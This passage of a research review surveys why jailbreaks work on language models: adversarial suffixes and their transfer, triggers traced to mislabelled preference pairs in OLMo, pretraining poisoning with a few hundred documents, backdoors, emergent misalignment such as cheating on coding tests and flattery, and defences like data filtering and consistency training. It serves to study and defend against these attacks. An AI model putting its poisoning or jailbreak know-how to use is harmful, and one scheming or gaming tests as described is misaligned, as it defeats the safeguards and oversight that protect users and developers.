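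Rando and Vaiter then measured the perplexity of their strings:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. On all four models, the strings had far higher perplexity than ordinary text of similar length. Rando and Vaiter infer that such sequences rarely or never occurred in training, and take this as support for the idea that the backdoors emerged in training without anyone planting them.

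The inference is weak, because almost every possible string is improbable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens. If only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made a model begin a certain harmful answer, about 10⁵⁰ strings would still do so. For any model, tokens drawn uniformly at random have an average −log p of at least log 32,000, or a perplexity of at least 32,000. Rando and Vaiter's search used the whole vocabulary and did not favour probable tokens, so it would probably have returned improbable strings whatever made them effective.

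The trigger for a planted backdoor would not need low perplexity either. Supervised training usually teaches a model to predict only the answer, so the model need not learn to predict a trigger in the user's message. Perplexity is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone planted these strings.

Every behaviour of a model emerges in training in the sense that training sets the parameters. The more specific claim is that training linked these strings, or something in them, to harmful content. If the strings are so improbable because nothing like them occurred in the training data, that is evidence against a direct link.

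A better test would compare harmful targets with harmless ones, because if a search can find a string for almost any short text, success with harmful openings shows only that inputs give fine control over outputs. All 50 of Rando and Vaiter's targets were harmful. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) tested both kinds and found that making models produce harmful text from gibberish was no harder than making them produce harmless text. The difficulty depended on the target's length and predictability. Gibberish also often made the target text more probable than natural prompts did.

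These results suggest that the strings work because there are so many possible inputs, and safety training does little to restrict what such inputs can do. Learned associations may still matter once the reply has begun. Rando and Vaiter's search only had to produce the opening of an answer, and Qi and colleagues' experiments with supplied openings show that a model will often continue from there.

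### Why a string that works on one model can fail on another

If a string worked because it resembled text found in every large corpus, it should work on most models trained on such corpora. Meade and colleagues tested this on 13 open models. They used combinations of models that Zou and colleagues had reported as good sources of transferable strings, and generated three strings from each combination. A separate model judged the replies, and they subtracted the success rate without the string from the success rate with it, using the same requests.

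The strings transferred to some models and not others. On the six models that had preference training for safety, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average increase in success was close to zero. Strings generated on Llama 2 7B did not reliably work on Llama 2 13B, or the reverse, although the two presumably learned from much the same text. Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original scoring and models and got results similar to the original ones, so the earlier finding seems to have held for the models it covered but not for models in general.

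A string's failure to transfer between models is not always informative. Strings generated on Llama 2 13B itself raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average, so it is unsurprising that strings from other models did no better. In the mixture account, a string could be evidence for the same unwanted component in two models but too weak to overcome the lower prior in one of them. Meade and colleagues stress that transferable strings may exist even though their searches did not reliably find them.

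Meade and colleagues also tried a method that produces fluent text, and this too transferred inconsistently between models, so a string's lack of meaning may not be the main obstacle to transfer. A search on one model may fit that model's peculiarities whether or not the result is readable.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for what distinguishes suffixes that transfer to other requests. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small models and tested each suffix on the other 99 requests in their dataset. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. How far the suffix moved the model's activation away from the refusal direction predicted success much better. With the other measures at their average values, a one-standard-deviation increase in this movement multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama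 3.2 1B and 37 on Llama 2 7B.

The weak effect of meaning suggests that these suffixes suppress refusal in general instead of evoking a particular subject. But the movement away from refusal is close to a restatement of the suffixes' success, because a suffix that stops a refusal will usually lower the refusal signal, whatever the reason it works. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 also transferred better to Qwen2.5 3B, which was easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama.

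By contrast, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied readable framings, testing 33 jailbreak strategies on 20 open-weight models. It measured how similar two models were by finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's activations, then calculating how far these sets overlapped. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but no very similar pair showed weak transfer. Training one model on another's answers to harmless prompts made the two more similar and increased transfer, so the relationship is more than a correlation.

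The later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), reports that persona framings transfer far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language jailbreaks use representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. The hypothesis predicts this for personas, which appear throughout ordinary text. But ciphers also fail on models that cannot decode them, as Wei and colleagues found with Base64 on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

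Which strings work depends on more than the text that all models share. Meade and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B's official chat version, which was preference-trained, with three models fine-tuned from the same base model on supervised examples. One of the three had learned from the chat version's own replies. All three refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, but searches found effective strings for them much faster, and the strings worked more often. The models had the same pretraining, so the difference must come from what developers did afterwards. Preference training may not be the whole reason, since a much smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters was about as vulnerable after preference training as after supervised training on the same data.

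## How far does training data decide which contexts trigger a model?

If training data creates trigger contexts, changing the data and retraining the model should change which contexts trigger it. Few researchers can run this test. It requires a model's complete training data and intermediate versions, and most developers publish neither. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both for its OLMo models, so the clearest case of a trigger traced to its source in the training data comes from them.

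### A trigger traced to its training data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that OLMo 2 was more likely to answer a harmful request when the user added a harmless instruction about the form of the reply, such as a word limit or a request for formal English. They call this distractor-triggered compliance. Nobody designed the trigger, and ordinary users often add such instructions. Safety tests can easily miss this behavior because they usually present harmful requests without them.

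OLMo 2 learned to be an assistant from supervised examples and then from preference pairs, through direct preference optimization. After the supervised stage, the 7-billion-parameter version almost never gave a harmful reply, with or without a formatting instruction. After preference training, it still refused nearly all plain harmful requests, but 7.6% of its replies were harmful when a formatting instruction was added. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate was 25%. The 7.6% figure comes from 120 requests with 100 replies to each. GPT-5 mini judged the replies, and a human agreed with 90.6% of a sample of its verdicts. Since the model had the same pretraining before and after preference training, the trigger must have come from post-training.

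The preference data contained 378,341 pairs, which an automated process had produced. It collected replies to each prompt from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o score them. The best reply became the chosen one, and a random other reply became the rejected one. To find out which pairs were responsible for the trigger, Xiao and Aranguri compared two kinds of vector:

b = ā(p, new reply) − ā(p, old reply)

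d = ā(q, chosen reply) − ā(q, rejected reply)

Here p is a prompt to which the model replies differently after preference training, and q is the prompt in a training pair. The average activation over the tokens of a reply is ā, always calculated in the model as it was before preference training. The vector b gives the direction in which the model's behaviour changed, and d gives the direction in which one training pair pushes it. If the cosine similarity between b and d is high, that pair probably contributed to the change.

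This method can reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. The researchers compared random user prompts with random training pairs and grouped those with similar scores. Some groups reflected harmless habits, such as putting headings in bold or giving longer answers to greetings. Another group contained harmful requests with detailed instructions. The model had refused these requests before preference training but answered them afterwards.

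Xiao and Aranguri then averaged b over 150 prompts that showed the trigger and ranked all the training pairs by their similarity to this average. Most of the pairs near the top were mislabelled, with a chosen reply that complied with a harmful request and a rejected reply that refused. In one, the user asked for an insult in mock-medieval English, which the chosen reply supplied and the rejected reply declined to write.

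To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, the researchers changed the data and repeated the preference training. They either removed the highest-ranked pairs or switched their labels, which usually made the refusal the chosen reply. As a control, they did the same with random pairs. These are the resulting rates of harmful replies to requests with a formatting instruction, compared with 7.6% for the original data:

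| Pairs changed | Highest-ranked removed | Random removed | Highest-ranked switched | Random switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 6.8% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| 12,000 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 30,000 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful replies by 63%. Removing random pairs made little difference, so it matters which pairs the model learns from. Switching the labels of the 30,000 pairs reduced harmful replies by 78%, but this result is harder to interpret because switching random labels also reduced them by about a third. Reversed labels contradict the rest of the data, so they may weaken preference training and leave the model closer to its earlier state, in which it refused. The model's score on school maths problems supports this explanation, because it fell from 72.5% to about 68% whether the switched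 pairs were highly ranked or random.

Removing data from particular source models had the largest effect. Four of the 20 models wrote an unusually large share of the chosen replies in the highest-ranked pairs. When Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair containing a reply from any of the four, harmful replies fell by 85%. However, these models wrote the chosen reply in more than 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the data, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing the same number of pairs at random.

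These experiments explain where the harmful replies came from better than they explain why a formatting instruction triggers them. The mislabelled pairs may have linked harmful replies directly to such instructions, since some, like the request for a medieval insult, combined harmful content with an instruction about style. Or the pairs may have weakened refusal in general, so that an extra instruction was enough to make the model comply. Adding the averaged vector to the model's activations before preference training raised harmful replies from 0% to 29% for requests with a formatting instruction, but hardly affected requests without one. The model must therefore have processed the two kinds of request differently even when it refused both.

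Ranking pairs by both how harmful the chosen reply was and how well it followed instructions might have settled this. Xiao and Aranguri tried such a ranking and concluded that it worked less well than ranking by harmfulness alone, but it did better in three of six comparisons. A clearer test would be to retrain the model twice, once with only the mislabelled pairs that contain a formatting instruction removed, and once with only the other mislabelled pairs removed.

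Preference training can also strengthen role-play jailbreaks. In OLMo 3 7B, the same method found a group of harmful role-play prompts. The model gave harmful replies to 39.3% of them before preference training and 70.0% afterwards. The researchers did not retrain this model, so it is less certain which training pairs caused the increase. Still, the result suggests that stories in the pretraining data may not be the only reason role-play works.

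### Changing what a model reads about AI

Testing pretraining in the same way requires training models from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to find out whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI system. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, the training data also included synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems acted as their developers would want in one model's documents but not in the other's. The added text made up about 1% of the data.

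The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the bad action. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. Before post-training, the scores were:

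| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by added text | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 45% | 40% |
| With added text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The text about aligned AI had a large effect, even on scenarios it did not cover. The effect of the text about misaligned AI was much smaller and limited to the scenarios it covered. Removing most mentions of AI from the standard text also lowered the score, to 31% on the covered scenarios, so ordinary discussion of AI in pretraining data apparently makes models somewhat more likely to choose the bad action.

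Much of the benefit remained after post-training. All the models went through the same supervised and preference training, which included many safety examples. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with standard pretraining scored 34% on the covered scenarios, and the model trained on text about aligned AI scored 9%.

The other model, which had read extra text about misaligned AI, had the highest score before post-training but afterwards scored lower than the model with standard pretraining. More text about a behaviour therefore does not always make it more likely in the finished assistant, which is a problem for any simple version of the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

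This study measures misalignment, not vulnerability to jailbreaks. No user in these scenarios is trying to get content the model would normally refuse, and choosing between two written actions is much easier than producing a harmful answer. The results support the more general claim that pretraining text about a kind of character changes what a model does when a prompt gives it that character. The same could be true of the villains and hackers that jailbreak prompts often ask a model to play, but testing this would require changing the pretraining text about those characters.

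Pretraining text seems to have the most effect for its size when it comes last. Tice and colleagues added the documents about aligned AI only in a final stage that made up about 1% of pretraining. After post-training, this model had a misalignment score of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on the documents throughout pretraining, which saw about ten times as much of the added text.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* used an equally short stage to study refusal itself. It continued pretraining several copies of one partly trained model, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. This was about 1% of the text each copy had been trained on by then. Every copy then received the same post-training, and the kind of text added affected how much refusal a copy lost in preference training. The effect of post-training therefore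 depends partly on earlier training data, which makes it difficult to attribute a trigger entirely to one stage.

### Triggers planted on purpose

Researchers who plant a backdoor know which association they added to the training data, so they can measure how much data a model needs to learn it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The trigger did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but about 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models needed no more than the smallest, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

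These triggers made the models produce gibberish. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a partly trained model switch from English to German. They tested harmful compliance only in fine-tuning, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had already been through pretraining and safety training. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But they did not test whether a trigger planted in pretraining would survive safety training, so their results do not show that planting 250 documents could create a lasting jailbreak.

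The results suggest that a model can learn an association from very little text if the text is consistent. Most phrases in jailbreaks also appear in many harmless documents, which should weaken any link between those phrases and harmful content. But if a rare phrase nearly always precedes the same kind of text, a model might learn the link from only a few hundred examples. Kim and colleagues proposed something similar for refusal cues when they found that distinctive openings seemed easier to learn than common ones.

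In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether effects planted in pretraining data survive post-training. They planted four effects in models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 0.1% of the pretraining data for each. Three were still measurable after supervised and preference training: a trigger for gibberish, a trigger that made the model repeat its prompt, and a bias towards certain products and false facts. The fourth, a jailbreak trigger, did not make harmful replies more common.

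According to Zhang and colleagues, the model could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request even before safety training, so safety training did not cause this failure. The trigger did affect the replies, but it often made them incoherent. Their models were trained on only about 5% as much text as a full OLMo training run, so a more capable model might learn the jailbreak trigger. Whether such a trigger would survive post-training is also a more open question now, because *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in the pretraining of models with up to 4 billion parameters survived ordinary post-training.

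The contrast with fine-tuning fits the idea that a trigger works by bringing out an ability the model already has. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could already write coherent answers, so it only had to learn when to give them. The models in the pretraining experiment would have had to learn both. Studies of model internals also fit this idea. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had deliberately included harmless triggers for switching language. These triggers worked up to 99% of the time, and the study concludes that they activate mechanisms the model already has. Lasnier and colleagues found that the attention heads activated by such triggers overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language.

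If harmful compliance works the same way, training on a trigger can create a new route to an answer without teaching the model anything new about the subject. Planted triggers would then resemble ordinary framings more than their unusual wording suggests. However, the comparison may not hold, because choosing a language is a simple decision that every reply requires, while a refusal depends on what the model has recognised in the request.

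### When a trigger spreads

Experiments disagree about whether a backdoor, like a password, works only with the exact trigger. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models generally refused harmful requests accompanied by a different but similar-looking trigger. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, in backdoored versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, words other than the planted trigger could also bring out harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The results may differ because some training data contrasted prompts with and without the trigger more clearly. Similarly, in Xue and colleagues' experiments, harmless examples reduced over-refusal only when they closely matched the harmful ones.

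A model can also learn a trigger that nobody intended. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Developers have several ways of preventing this, and a model treated with them may look safe in ordinary tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that such a model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. The paper compares this to a backdoor, except that the model learns it incidentally. The hypothesis about jailbreaks is very similar, but it concerns answers to requests the model would otherwise refuse, not general misalignment.

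Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to predict how far a behaviour will spread. They trained models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, flattering users who were wrong, and cheating on coding tests. Each model learned one behaviour under one of 15 system prompts. With two base models to start from, this made 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how closely each behaviour stayed tied to its system prompt:

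narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of replies under the training prompt and in 30% under the others, the narrowness is 60 percentage points. If it mentions them equally often under all these prompts, the narrowness is zero.

The researchers expected a behaviour to spread more widely when the system prompt used in training kept the model close to its default persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's average activations from their values with no system prompt. Behaviours learned under prompts with larger distances tended to spread less, with a correlation between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely,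 while one learned under a more unusual persona often remained limited to that persona.

They also changed the distance directly by training a model to respond to ordinary web text under a playful system prompt as it would with no system prompt. They then taught it a behaviour under the playful prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Making the playful persona resemble some other personas also reduced narrowness, usually by less, so closeness to the default is probably only part of the explanation.

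A behaviour may spread to other contexts even when the prompt explicitly forbids it. Zhao and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which cheating learned under one system prompt persisted under prompts that forbade it. They also cite OpenAI's account of a chatbot whose training rewarded metaphors about creatures under a nerdy persona. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot began to mention goblins where they were out of place.

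A model can also start to give harmful answers in a context that no training example linked to them. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when there was no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them in that setting. With a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model had accepted none.

This makes it harder to trace triggers to their source. Searching the training data for a jailbreak's wording may find nothing, because the model learned the association from text that looks different to us but has a similar internal representation. Xiao and Aranguri's method avoids some of this difficulty by comparing activations instead of words.

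### The same data, trained again

If training data decided which contexts trigger a model, two models trained on the same data should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using models from DataDecide. That project trained three models with 1 billion parameters on each of 25 data recipes, using 100 billion tokens per model. A recipe is a collection of text and the choices about how to filter, deduplicate and mix it. The three models for each recipe differed only in their random seed, a number that set the model's initial parameters and the order of the texts.

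Chang and colleagues made two versions of each of these 75 base models with the same safety post-training, changing only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers used a classifier called WildGuard to identify refusals. For each model, they calculated how often it failed to refuse each prompt, giving a list of 3,212 rates.

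The researchers compared these lists by their correlation. Since 20 replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. They therefore divided each correlation by a measure of how reliable the two lists were:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the lists, estimated by comparing the odd-numbered replies from each model with the even-numbered ones. If r were 0.90 and both reliabilities were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be about 0.95. Averaged over the recipes, the results were these:

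| What two models have in common | Corrected correlation | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | A lead of 10 to 20 points for one attack template is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

In the table, a prompt counts as reliably breaking a model if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times out of ten. An attack template is standard jailbreak text that can be combined with different requests. Out of 91 templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

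Training on the same data made little difference. The correlation between two models from different runs was 0.811 if they were trained on the same corpus and 0.779 if they were not. Sharing a run added another 0.173, more than five times the effect of sharing a corpus. This pattern held for all 25 recipes. A model's vulnerabilities can therefore identify its run. By matching lists of vulnerabilities, Chang and colleagues found the right run for all 75 models they tried, but they found the right recipe in only 24 of 50 cases when the list came from a run they had not used as a reference.

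The seed itself did not matter. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with the same seed, initial parameters and order of texts, the new models' correlation with the original ones was only about 0.84. Graphics processors can give slightly different results for the same calculation, and these differences can grow over a long training run. In another test, sharing only the initial parameters or only the order of the texts had no detectable effect. A complete description of the data and the training procedure would therefore not be enough to predict exactly which jailbreaks work.

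This is the strongest evidence against the idea that data alone decides which contexts trigger a model. It may also help explain why adversarial suffixes transfer so unevenly between models. The finding doesn't seem to depend on the classifier or on one set of safety examples. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies themselves, models from the same run were still clearly more alike. Replacing the safety data in supervised training with other public data also gave almost the same difference between runs.

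### What the models still have in common

The correlation of 0.779 between models trained on different corpora is still high. Its square is about 0.61, so one model's rates would account for roughly 61% of the variation in the other's. For two runs on the same data, the figure is about 66%. Most of what makes a jailbreak prompt strong or weak is therefore the same for all of these models.

This agreement could come from associations that models would learn from any large collection of text. The recipes differ in their sources and filtering, but most probably contain stories, instructions and arguments. If a fictional frame weakens refusal because fiction often contains harmful acts, it should do so for models trained on almost any of these collections. Swapping one broad corpus for another is therefore a weaker test of the hypothesis than adding or removing the text that is supposed to create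 an association, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI.

But this agreement could have other causes, because all the models in the main comparison received the same post-training and some prompts are more obviously harmful than others. To examine this, Chang and colleagues combined templates with harmful requests to make 1,212 prompts. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. The remainder measured whether a particular template worked unusually well with a particular request. For this remainder, models from the same run had a correlation 0.525 higher than models that shared only data, up from 0.210 before the subtraction. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the correlation between runs must have been below about 0.5. Largely the same templates and requests are strong across runs, but the combinations that work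 overlap much less.

This is consistent with the hypothesis if the data teaches broad associations and the details vary between runs. The hypothesis then predicts which kinds of framing tend to weaken refusal, but not whether a particular prompt will work on a particular model. That is a weaker claim than saying a jailbreak's wording can be traced to identifiable training text. A stronger claim is possible in some cases. For example, OLMo 2 7B and 32B came from separate pretraining runs, but both became more likely to comply when a request included a formatting instruction.

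Training data affects how often a model fails to refuse more than it affects which prompts the model fails on. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in the models' average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the particular pretraining run, and 19% to the order of the post-training examples. These estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe's share. A developer's choice of data may make a model safer or less safe overall, even if it does little to determine which jailbreaks still work.

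All of these models are small. The difference between runs also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and was somewhat smaller at 1 billion, but we can't infer from three small sizes what happens in models hundreds of times larger. Larger models trained on much more text might learn the same associations more consistently. Testing this would take a lot of computing time, since a single run with 7 billion parameters takes about 15,000 hours on an A100 processor and the comparison needs several runs. WildGuard also missed many refusals. The average failure rate was 52.8% by its labels, but 27.8% after the researchers corrected it using human labels. A reply that does not refuse is also not necessarily a harmful answer.

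Differences between runs also limit what we can conclude from experiments that train only one model for each version of the data. Chang and colleagues found that comparing one model from each of two recipes gave the wrong order of average failure rates 23.4% of the time. Tice and colleagues did only one pretraining run for each version, and their error bars reflect different wordings of the questions, not different runs. The rise in misalignment from 45% to 51% after they added text about misaligned AI could easily be due to chance differences between runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large for that, although nobody has measured how much misalignment scores vary between runs.

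## Can training remove the effect?

Xiao and Aranguri weakened one trigger by removing the training pairs behind it. Researchers can seldom trace a jailbreak to particular training examples, so most defences change something more general: what the model knows, how it responds to a framing, what makes it refuse, or how it reasons before it answers. All can make jailbreaks rarer, but each leaves different weaknesses, and some have faced much harder tests than others.

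### Removing the content from pretraining

A framing cannot bring back facts that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning such facts by training them from scratch on text from which they had removed most dual-use biology (material that could help both ordinary research and weapons development).

Their filter has two stages. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use topics. Any training document with at least two of these terms then goes to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. More than 90% of documents skip the classifier because they contain too few of the terms, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the language model. A stricter version leaves out the classifier and removes every document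 with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to dangerous work but harmless in itself. The original questions are a poor test because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. On this harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filter did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

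Filtering's advantage over post-training was clearest when the researchers tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, while earlier defences based on post-training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these defences, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. In the same study, it quickly stopped working even when the models were fine-tuned on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. We would expect this difference if post-training suppresses knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

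Ten thousand steps is still not many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more, and they think the main obstacle would be getting good data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

Someone can also put the missing facts in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because the filter had removed facts about biology but not the ability to read a passage and use it. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so it complements filtering. But fine-tuning a model and then giving it the abstract defeated every combination of defenses the researchers tried. How much this matters depends on where the passage comes from, since a person who can find the right paper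 could also read it without the model's help.

Filtering pretraining data seems to limit what a model knows but not its willingness to behave harmfully. Maini and colleagues and, separately, Li and colleagues removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, and after safety training the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini and colleagues' models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, while insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. Tice and colleagues' experiments on misalignment fit this view, because adding text about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's choices more than removing most mentions of AI did.

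In the mixture account, filtering the training data is meant to bring the weight of the unwanted component close to zero. These results suggest that this works only when few documents contain the unwanted content. A developer could filter out techniques for modifying a virus, but removing quarrels, lies and threats would mean discarding most fiction.

The study did not test jailbreaks in the narrow sense, because its models had not been trained as assistants and so had no refusals to get past. Filtering also has a different drawback from over-refusal, because a filtered model lacks the knowledge to help even a legitimate virologist. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let its model consult a restricted database when serving trusted users. They also added false biology to the training data, hoping that errors would be harder to correct than gaps. This gave no clear benefit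 and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

### Training a model to ignore the framing

If a model refuses a plain request, developers can use consistency training to teach it to refuse the same request inside a story. Irpan and colleagues applied this method to jailbreaks in 2025. They recorded a model's answers to plain harmful requests, which were mostly refusals, and fine-tuned the model to give the same answers when those requests were wrapped in jailbreak prompts.

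Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that copying fixed answers mostly teaches a model the surface forms in its training data. In their version, the model in training, called the student, writes its own reply to the wrapped request. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, sees only the plain request and calculates how probable it finds each token of the student's reply. The training signal for token t is

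δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the plain request, x̃ is the wrapped one, and y is the student's reply. Suppose the student begins a film scene with a word to which it gives a probability of 90%, and the teacher, whose prompt doesn't mention a film, gives the same word 1%. Then δ is log 90, or about 4.5, and training makes that opening less probable. If the student refuses in words to which the teacher also gives a high probability, δ is close to zero and little changes. Summing δ over the tokens and averaging over the student's replies gives a KL divergence, which Qi and colleagues used to measure how deep safety training goes.

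Ideally, the student would respond as if the framing were absent, much as Ackerman and Panickssery wanted their model to ignore long runs of bad examples.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests wrapped in role-play or invented scenarios, and tested them on 100 other requests wrapped in the same way. Attack success fell from between 32% and 38% to about 1% or less with the new method, and to about 4% or less with fixed answers. A harder test followed. For each defended model, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on 15 of the test requests, then gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others. They also measured what the training had cost in ability. Each cell gives the result for the original model, then for training on fixed answers, then for training on the student's own replies:

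| Model | Adaptive attack success | Graduate-level science questions | Maths problems | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% / 17% / 0% | 41% / 39% / 43% | 89% / 88% / 89% | 84% / 45% / 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 12% / 1% | 57% / 17% / 38% | 81% / 57% / 59% | 84% / 77% / 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% / 0% / 0% | 63% / 4% / 58% | 91% / 7% / 88% | 74% / 10% / 62% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract and main text give several conflicting figures for how often the adaptive attack beat the fixed-answer method.

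A defence that withstands an attacker trained to beat it has passed a much better test than one that faces only old prompts. But performance on other tasks matters too. After training on fixed answers, gpt-oss-20b resisted every attack but could hardly answer science questions, solve maths problems or follow instructions, so its perfect score is weak evidence of safety. The new method damaged that model far less, but it is hard to call the damage to Qwen3-8B minimal when its scores fell by 19 percentage points on science and 22 on maths.

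In this study, the training carried over to new harmful requests and to new wordings of familiar framings. The study didn't test other kinds of framing, such as a cipher, an adversarial suffix or a change of tense. Every wrapped prompt in training and in the fixed test set used role-play or a scenario, and the attacking model worked from examples of the same sort. The training may not carry over to other kinds of framing, since Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 resisted role-play but was still vulnerable to Base64.

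In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues used the same method to train models to volunteer safety warnings. They trained on subjects such as medicines and chemicals and tested on others, such as children and animals. The method beat the fixed-answer one on two of three models. This kind of training can therefore carry over to new subjects, which is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show whether it carries over to new framings.

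It is also unclear how much over-refusal the jailbreak training causes. All the wrapped requests in it were harmful, so a student could satisfy the objective by refusing anything that looks like role-play. Han and colleagues report that training on fixed answers made gpt-oss-20b refuse far too much, but their jailbreak results include no refusal rates for harmless stories. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful questions about the past, refusals of borderline harmless requests rose sharply. Adding harmless wrapped requests and training the student to answer them as if they were asked plainly might prevent this.

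Consistency training also depends on how the teacher, the original model, responds to plain requests. If the teacher answers a plainly worded harmful request, the student learns to answer the wrapped version too.

### Several ways to refuse

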